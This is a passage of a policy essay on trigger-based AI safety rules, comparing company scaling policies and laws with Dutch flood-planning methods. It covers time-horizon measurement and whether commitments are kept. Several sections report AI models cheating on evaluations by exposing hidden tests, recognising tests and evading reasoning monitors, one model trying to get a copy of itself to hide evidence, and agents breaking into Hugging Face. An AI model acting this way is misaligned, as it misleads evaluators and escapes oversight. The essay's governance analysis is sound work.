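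The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. If their main reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because its standards are flexible and Anthropic can change them at any time. That is mostly right for the AI research threshold, where only the two conditional promises to delay fit the usual definition of an if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the policy's first version had promised a pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing.

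The policy is firmer on weapons that already exist. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic technical training who want help making such weapons. These protections include automatic filters on dangerous conversations, controls on who may use the model without the filters, and measures against theft.

### What triggers a legal duty

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act build on company frameworks like these, according to GovAI. But the laws apply to developers based on a different kind of threshold.

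Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

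SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act also applies to the largest developers.

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, while capability thresholds determine what a developer has to do about a particular model. A legislature needs both because a rule about dangerous capabilities is useless unless someone has to test for them, and testing every small company's model would be expensive.

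The great advantage of training compute as a signpost is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is a much weaker indicator of danger, especially if dangerous abilities spread to small, cheap models.

California's SB 53 lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did, but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes it easier to punish companies that break their commitments, but it doesn't strengthen weak commitments and may discourage companies from promising much. Anthropic keeps its framework for complying with SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy.

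### Proposals for governments

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, often called for "evidence-based policy". Some of them meant that legislators should wait for evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe. The newsletter Transformer objected that everyone hopes never to have such evidence.

A paper on evidence-based policy by a group of prominent researchers proposed a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to candidate policy responses. The conditions could be specific model capabilities or specific demonstrated harms. Legislators could then agree in advance on how to respond to a condition, even if they disagree about whether it will ever arise.

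Demonstrated harm is solid evidence, but it comes only after the first damage, like the flood trigger on the Waas. Capability tests can reveal a danger before it causes harm, but they may be wrong. Harm is probably the better trigger for fraud or bad advice, but it would come far too late for a weapon that could kill millions.

Transformer describes three views on who should write and enforce the commitments. Companies could write and enforce their own voluntarily, governments could make companies write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer argues for the second option, because nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to put specific thresholds into law, and companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces. It also warns that legislators who start work only after a model crosses a tripwire might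 need another 24 months to pass a law.

That delay is a lead time, and it counts both for and against the second option. A law that makes companies keep their promises gives the government no response of its own, so if the promises turn out to be inadequate, the legislature still needs 24 months to respond.

In 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments, including at least those of the United States and China, would agree to stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The signatories' public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come.

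Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, could continue. A general system could also continue if its developer showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002% (one in 50,000), which the proposal takes from nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate such a figure for a reactor because they know how its parts fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of an AI system, so a strict regulator could never grant the exemption and a lenient one could accept almost any number.

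The treaty appeals to people who fear a catastrophe but think a pause now would be premature or politically impossible. Its critics object that governments would let companies race until they are close to catastrophe and then count on being able to stop them. The proposal also relies on countries to check each other's compliance, on the grounds that they would have an interest in doing so, but it does not explain how they would detect a secret training run.

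Triggers for the speed of AI research are even less developed than those for the release of dangerous models. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How the designs compare with adaptive pathways

The table breaks the main examples down into the parts of a trigger-based policy. The first column of details gives both what to measure and the threshold.

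| Policy | Measure and threshold | Response | Deadline | Who decides | If the response isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's weapons example | Model can guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon | Prevent such advice, secure the weights | Before deployment or storage | Developer or regulator | No deployment or storage, probably a pause |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Risk score of "high" | Reduce the risk to "medium", protect the weights | Before deployment | The company | No deployment |
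| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Model significantly helps a non-expert with biological threats | Chosen case by case | Before the model reaches the critical level or goes into use | The company | Pause or other protections |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI replaces its researchers, or progress doubles | Security, monitoring, tests, outside review | Dates in a separate roadmap | Chief executive and scaling officer | Delay in two competitive situations |
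| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Notification within two weeks | European Commission | Fines or restrictions |
| Conditional treaty | AI too close to loss of control | Halt unsafe training | Immediate | AI safety institutes | A halt needs little preparation, apart from verification |

Planners who use DAPP would find much of this familiar, but AI policies generally lack DAPP's metro map, which shows several actions a planner can switch to when the current one fails. Most AI policies offer one response, plus a pause if that response isn't ready. Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire is an exception because it leaves two pathways open. If AI becomes much better at changing people's minds, he suggests a closer review, after which the developer might restrict the use of AI for persuasion or allow it widely. Restricting it could give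 an advantage to people who break the rules, and allowing it could make it easier to turn wealth into political power.

Lead times get more attention but are rarely quantified. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that developers forecast when a model will reach a tripwire and work backwards to what they need to build by then. Anthropic's roadmap uses calendar dates for this purpose. The in-house jailbreak testing had a target date of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed it on 6 October 2026. A calendar date works well if AI progresses as expected, but it doesn't adjust automatically if progress doubles in speed.

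Anthropic once had something closer to a decision node. Its original policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away from a dangerous threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If it grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold increase takes

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

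or about ten months. If progress doubles in speed and effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the same buffer lasts only five months. A safeguard with a lead time of eight months would then be ready in the first case and three months late in the second. This is the same problem as the dike with a fixed trigger of 35 centimetres. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence and dropped the requirement in October 2024. The replacement called for a case that models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, which is sensible if the number was unreliable, but it leaves outsiders unable to calculate whether the warning is long enough.

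The company frameworks have something like adaptation tipping points. Protection against amateurs is enough until a model can help a well-funded team design new weapons, when the developer needs protection against much stronger attackers. The companies define these points by conditions rather than dates, as the Dutch do with sea-level rise. A developer could use slow and fast forecasts of AI progress to estimate a range of sell-by dates for each safeguard and decide which replacement to start on first.

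Triggers for relaxing a rule are the rarest kind. The closest example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is that the company's promise to delay ends if it loses its lead, which depends on competitors rather than on a finding that the danger has passed. An earlier version let the company use lighter safeguards for a model shown to be far enough from the thresholds, but the thresholds themselves stayed in place.

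Companies relax thresholds by rewriting the policy. In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the company had first considered, no longer justified stronger safeguards and would instead prompt further tests. The decision may well have been right. If Anthropic had stated in advance what evidence would justify it, outsiders could have checked whether the evidence had changed or only the company's willingness to adopt the stronger safeguards.

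## Can AI signposts be read early enough?

AI signposts can give enough warning for a response that takes a few months to prepare. If the response takes a year and a half, its trigger has to be set far below the dangerous level, and on recent estimates of the pace of AI, the best models have already passed that trigger. AI abilities are also harder to measure than sea level. A model may recognise that it is being tested, developers may train models towards a test, and the company that a trigger would restrict often does the measuring.

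### What makes a good signpost

In their 2018 paper on monitoring, Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by five criteria:

- Measurability: people can observe the signpost and tell when it has reached its trigger.
- Timeliness: the signal leaves enough time to prepare the response and carry it out.
- Reliability: false alarms and missed alarms are both rare.
- Convincibility: decision makers believe the signal, because they trust its source or because it fits what they already know.
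- Institutional connectivity: the signal reaches a body that can act on it, in a form that suits how that body makes decisions.

A signpost that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Sea level gives early warning, but officials may find flood damage more convincing. Environment signposts, such as sea level, track outside conditions that could make a plan fail, while performance signposts, such as flood damage, track whether the plan is meeting its objectives. For the licensing law, the abilities of new models are an environment signpost, and serious incidents are a performance signpost.

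Even two environmental signposts can become detectable years apart. Haasnoot and colleagues simulated a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of the simulated futures, a trend in rainfall shortages became statistically clear between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in summer river flow took about ten years longer.

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, look more closely at how much planners can learn from a signpost. They write its informativeness as a product:

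informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how well the monitored quantity tracks the uncertainty that matters, and observability is how well planners can determine that quantity from noisy data. Suppose planners worry about the size of a river's once-in-a-century flood. Monitoring that size directly would be perfectly relevant, but collecting enough data would take far too long. They can instead take each year's highest flow over 30 years and monitor the level that only a tenth of those years exceed. This is less relevant but much easier to observe.

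Raso and colleagues also have two criteria for the monitoring system as a whole. It should be complete, covering every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and parsimonious, using as few signposts as that allows. A second signpost that always moves with the first adds cost and a false sense of confirmation. This is a danger in AI, where many tests consist of programming problems that a computer can mark. If a model improves on five such tests at once, officials may have learned little more than they would from one.

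### Four signposts for AI

| Signpost | Type | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Environment | Known before training starts | Loosely related to danger |
| METR's time horizon | Environment | Comparable over several years | Mostly covers software tasks |
| Cyber tests | Environment | Close to one particular danger | No information about other dangers |
| Incident reports | Performance | Hard to dismiss | Usually late |

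Training compute is the easiest signpost to measure, but a legislature that monitored only compute would have seen nothing unusual during Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

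Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do in cyberattacks. These tests are more relevant to a trigger for cyber safeguards than a general measure of ability would be. AISI is part of the government, so its findings can reach ministers quickly. But a complete monitoring system would also need signposts for biological weapons and the speed of AI research.

Incidents can persuade people who have ignored test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The rise sped up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Incident reports give earlier warning if companies also have to report near misses inside their own systems, before anyone outside is harmed.

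### How METR's measure reached its ceiling

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

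chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

Researchers can estimate h only if the task set contains enough tasks that the model fails. For its January 2026 version, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Models soon outgrew this set too, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated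 horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

The worst case so far came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it submitted work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators counted such attempts:

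| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly the same as that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If horizons double every four months, the two figures are about 18 months of progress apart. A government with a trigger set anywhere between 12 and 270 hours could not have told whether Sol had reached it.

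METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly from scores that OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in AI. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but evaluators who use the trend to interpret unclear readings are likely to miss when AI departs from it, which is when a government most needs the signpost.

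METR published its update on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing press reports, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that METR can again measure the best models, at least on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

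### A week of which work?

A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week's work in every job. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

For the November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

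For a trigger on automated AI research, OpenAI's internal figures are probably more relevant. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. By October, the agents therefore had an even chance of completing tasks of about two or three hours, whereas Faisal puts that length at a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents were also much better at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, than at launching them, where they succeeded 35% of the time.

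In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data like these that benchmark horizons overstate both what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. He is probably right about what AI can do, but the evidence on how fast it is improving is less clear. By October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the agents' horizon at a fixed success rate had apparently more than doubled in seven months. Naam emphasises the horizon at an 80% success rate, which he finds grew much more slowly between June and October.

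So planners have to decide which success rate and kind of work their trigger refers to. An 80% horizon is more relevant if the danger comes from AI that works unsupervised for weeks, but a 50% horizon may be enough if an attacker can try again after each failure.

### Where to put the trigger

Suppose a government wants strict licensing in force before AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 167 hours, or one working month. Suppose also that it needs 18 months to bring the licensing into force. The 167-hour level is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that danger begins there.

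Let T be the dangerous level, L the lead time and D the doubling time. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) while the government prepares. It therefore has to start when the horizon reaches

trigger = T / 2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 7.4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.0 | 5.2 hours |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 2.3 hours |

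METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. Most estimates from 2026 are closer to four months, and METR's January update gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, above every trigger in the table except the first, which is 28 hours. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, the government would have about 27 months before they reached 167 hours, which is enough. If they doubled every four months, it would have 15 months, three fewer than it needs. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it has passed the 28-hour trigger too. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would be about seven months away from 167 hours.

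A dike has the same problem in a milder form. In the earlier example, the trigger had to drop from 35 to 20 centimetres when the sea rose twice as fast. AI horizons grow exponentially, so shortening the doubling time from seven months to four lowers the trigger by almost three quarters.

Planners can't know the doubling time in advance, either. A government that wrote its plan in 2025 and trusted the seven-month trend would have set its trigger at 28 hours. If the true doubling time was 89 days, the trigger needed to be 2.3 hours, only slightly above o3's 110 minutes. The government would have had to start almost immediately, based on a trend nobody had yet confirmed.

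*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these figures depend on METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the author could not test whether METR used stronger experts on harder tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at a doubling time of four months would shift the date when a model reaches the trigger by about five months. A 10% shorter doubling time, 3.6 months instead of four, would lower the trigger by 30%.

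The trend could also change. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past growth through the easier range is weak evidence about later growth. Outside that range, Fithian found a fairly steady relation between human time and difficulty for AI, which gives some support to the calculation above.

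A government has more control over the lead time than over any of these estimates. If it can cut the lead time from 18 months to six, the trigger rises from 7.4 hours to 59, assuming a four-month doubling time. This gives the government more time to learn whether the trend is continuing before it has to act. But 59 hours is far above the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier tasks, so the government would also have to fund longer tests.

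### False alarms and missed alarms

Noise also affects the choice of trigger. In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) calculate, for each possible trigger, the chance that it fires when conditions haven't changed, so that planners act and regret it, and the chance that it doesn't fire when the plan has reached its tipping point. A higher trigger leads to fewer regretted actions but more missed tipping points. The signpost is good enough to use if some range of triggers keeps both chances low.

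Their method suits the licensing law, which tightens if AI progress doubles in pace. Suppose that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic is a 95% interval, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and that the error is just as wide at any true pace. If the pace has really doubled, evaluators would then report the following:

| Trigger | Chance of firing if the pace has doubled | Chance of firing if the pace is unchanged |
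|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | Under 1% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 98% | 11% |

A legislature that wants to detect a doubling should therefore act on a reading well below two. In the earlier numerical example, the plan that started with light rules needed a 97% detection rate. A trigger of 1.3 would reach that rate, but only if ministers always acted on it in time. The plan that started with the middle rules needed only 25%, so even a trigger of 2.0 would be enough.

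These percentages don't include the time it takes to get a reading. METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, 85 days later. That is almost as long as the shortest estimate of how long horizons take to double. Planners should count the investigation as part of the lead time.

The reading also depends on which models the evaluators can test. Infobae reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of tests, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it included unreleased models. Anyone who tests only public models will read the signpost late. Employees have access to unreleased models, but their impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak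 evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### When the test affects the reading

Unlike the sea level, an AI model may behave differently when it is measured, if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

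The study measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they act on that recognition. But the ability to recognise tests seems to be growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that hides an ability causes a missed alarm, while cheating can cause a false one because the model appears to have solved a problem it bypassed.

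Visible misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so obvious, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A low reading on this signpost could mean that the danger has fallen or that the monitoring has failed, and planners would need a separate signpost to tell which.

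Developers can also distort a measure by training towards it. *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored, and that the topics were public. A developer could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replies that the exponential trend rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the trend but a weaker one of any single model's score, which trigger-based policies often depend on. Such policies also give developers a new reason to train for a low score, if a high one would bring expensive safeguards.

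The company being measured often has some control over the results as well. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Dutch water managers, by contrast, get their sea-level readings from institutes that have no commercial interest in dikes.

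### What if the harm comes first?

Critics of trigger-based policies worry that a catastrophe could happen before anyone has a clear signal. Haasnoot and colleagues partly agree. They note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal, and that waiting can be too risky when a measure takes a long time to put in place and being late would be disastrous. They think planners may have to decide on such measures in advance.

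The investigation at Anthropic gives the critics some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists who follow AI full time were surprised, a legislature would probably have been too. However, people watching for weak signals had some warning they could act on. Six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

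Supporters of triggers can therefore reply that a plan should have early-warning values as well as a final trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by the probability that they would appear by chance: strong below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal is enough to justify research or preparation, while an expensive dike normally needs a strong one. Under the licensing law, the regulator could hire staff at a reading of 1.3 and bring strict licensing into force at 1.5. Hiring early shortens the lead time of the final step, which the calculation above showed to be valuable. Early-warning values don't help if AI goes from harmless to dangerous between two readings.

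Another reply is to reverse the burden of proof. A precautionary trigger requires a response as soon as evaluators cannot rule out the dangerous ability. Karnofsky's limit evals work this way, since a developer has to assume danger once its model passes the hardest practical test. Noisy tests and suspected cheating then lead to more caution instead of more delay. Sol would have set off a precautionary trigger of 100 hours, because METR's data could not exclude a horizon that long.

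Precautionary triggers cause more false alarms, and the problem grows as models improve. Once models pass every test in a set, evaluators can no longer use those tests to rule out danger, so the trigger fires for every new model whether or not it is dangerous. Raso and colleagues observe that a trigger set low enough to fire every time is equivalent to a fixed robust policy. A government that uses precautionary triggers therefore has to keep paying for harder tests, or it will end up with permanent strict licensing without having openly chosen it.

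Outside evaluators are a good answer to companies measuring themselves. METR obtained training data, results from unreleased models and interviews at Anthropic that no public test could have provided. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research, which would at least make the measurements regular. But outside evaluators still have to test models that recognise tests, and companies may redact evidence, as Anthropic did.

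The critics' worry matters more when protections have longer lead times. Better tests and earlier warnings can make a trigger workable for safeguards that a developer could switch on within weeks. For protections that take years to build, such as security against the best-resourced attackers, a government or company that waited for a reliable reading would probably be too late. Raso and colleagues reach the same conclusion about flood defences. They find that planners may do better with a fixed robust action if no trigger keeps both regretted and missed actions acceptably rare and they can't find a better signpost.

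## Are triggers honoured when they are reached?

AI developers have carried out some of the responses they promised, mostly when the burden was manageable. In 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards once it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. In 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause, which no model had yet triggered. OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra when the model neared the highest cyber threshold in its framework, but it stopped less work than its written rule seems to require. Most of the other pauses in 2026 had no preset trigger and followed a security incident or a management decision.

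### Why a company may break a promise it meant

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan today can stop being the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for dams or dikes there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People who expect the government to give in will build anyway, even if ministers meant what they said.

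A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose a pause costs a company c, and the harm it avoids is worth h to the company. Breaking the promise costs r, in lost trust, departing staff or fines. When a model reaches the trigger, a company that considers only what lies ahead keeps its promise if

h + r ≥ c

With invented values of 20 for c, 15 for h and 8 for r, the company pauses, because h + r is 23, which is more than c. But if its competitors carry on, its own pause may avoid only a third of the harm. Then h is 5, the total is 13, and the company doesn't pause. It may not pause even if its competitors do, because it can rewrite its policy shortly before a model reaches the trigger. If it loses only 2 points of trust by doing so, instead of 8, the total is 17, which is also less than c.

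The company would have been glad to make the promise in all three cases. If it saw a 10% chance of ever reaching the trigger, its expected net loss from pausing was at most 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 points. It could easily gain more than that in goodwill from staff, customers and legislators. By the time a model reaches the trigger, the company has already benefited from the goodwill and faces the full loss from pausing.

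Governments also sometimes fail to act when a trigger is reached. In the licensing example, if ministers act on only half of the true signals, the detection rate can't exceed 50%, however good the evaluators are. At that rate, a plan can still work if it starts with the middle rules, but not if it starts with light rules.

### Anthropic keeps an affordable promise

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the ASL-3 rule, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal a model's weights, and take strong measures against misuse. If it couldn't do this in time, it had to pause. In the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

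The signal for ASL-3 was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported has not settled the question, partly because developers release stronger models before such a study ends. Anthropic treated this doubt as a reason to act and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. These included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

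Anthropic therefore responded without waiting for a definite reading. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer doing what it had written down in advance, and the trigger was a precautionary one. It was also an easy case. Anthropic reports that it could put the safeguards in place by itself, with acceptable disruption to its operations. In the terms of the inequality, c was small, so the episode doesn't show what the company would do if it had to give up its position in the race.

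### Anthropic withdraws an expensive one

In 2023, Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. When it returned to them, it concluded that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, whose highest standard would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible", and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

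On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Delays now depend mainly on what its competitors do. No model had yet reached the higher levels, and Anthropic writes openly that it chose to restructure the policy before one did. The company therefore removed the trigger rather than ignoring it once reached, and did so while the damage to its reputation was still fairly low, as in the example where r falls from 8 to 2.

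The new policy is also easy to change. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions.

One of the changes already matters. Under version 3.0, a model reached the AI research threshold if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up at the company is close to that, allowing for the different baselines. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to judge what caused the speed-up and where the trend is going. The new wording may be more accurate, but it gives the company more room to decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

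### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the pledge?

Anthropic argues in its defence that the pledge had achieved part of its purpose and could not achieve the rest. The pledge had led the company to build better safeguards, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen. Anthropic was uncertain about its test results, which made them weak evidence for others, and the US government turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

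Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply. It argues that this would have defeated the policy's purpose, and this is the strongest part of its case. Governments know they can't rely on a company to pause if it says openly that it won't do so alone, whereas a pledge with such loose definitions would have misled them until it was tested.

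Some defenders of conditional commitments also compare them with an immediate pause. In an online debate about the policies, one argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause around the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one. The defender's reasons were that the earlier pause would have removed almost no risk of catastrophe and that researchers would have lost many chances to do useful work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

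That argument about timing is reasonable and resembles the case for waiting in Fisher's model, but it supports the original trigger, which Anthropic has now given up. It also compares two pauses that were never close to happening, and the same defender concedes that political will for slowing AI has fallen well short of what supporters hoped. A critic replied that an early pause would have been valuable because it would have made later pauses more likely. The critic also thought that safety advocates had spent too much effort on company policies and should have campaigned for liability laws or limits on data centres. The defender answered that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both contain important elements of the company policies, while direct attempts to slow AI had made no progress. The dispute can't be settled, because it depends on what would have happened under a different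 strategy in 2023.

Critics mainly argue that voluntary commitments fail when they start to constrain a company. Anthropic's supporters had presented its policy as more than a plan. evhub (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, titled a post *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that transformative AI could come soon and that the world was unprepared, while he was working to get such policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. Readers who supported the policies because they expected a real pause have a fair complaint.

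The charge fits Version 3.0 fairly well, since Anthropic kept its promise when compliance was manageable and withdrew it when compliance looked very burdensome. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now makes a similar point, arguing that even one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

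Anthropic was probably right to withdraw a pledge that it didn't expect to keep. But if a plan depends on a company keeping a pledge to pause alone at great cost, planners should put the chance of that far below the 97% that the licensing example required.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had a written rule for the most dangerous models. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

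- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
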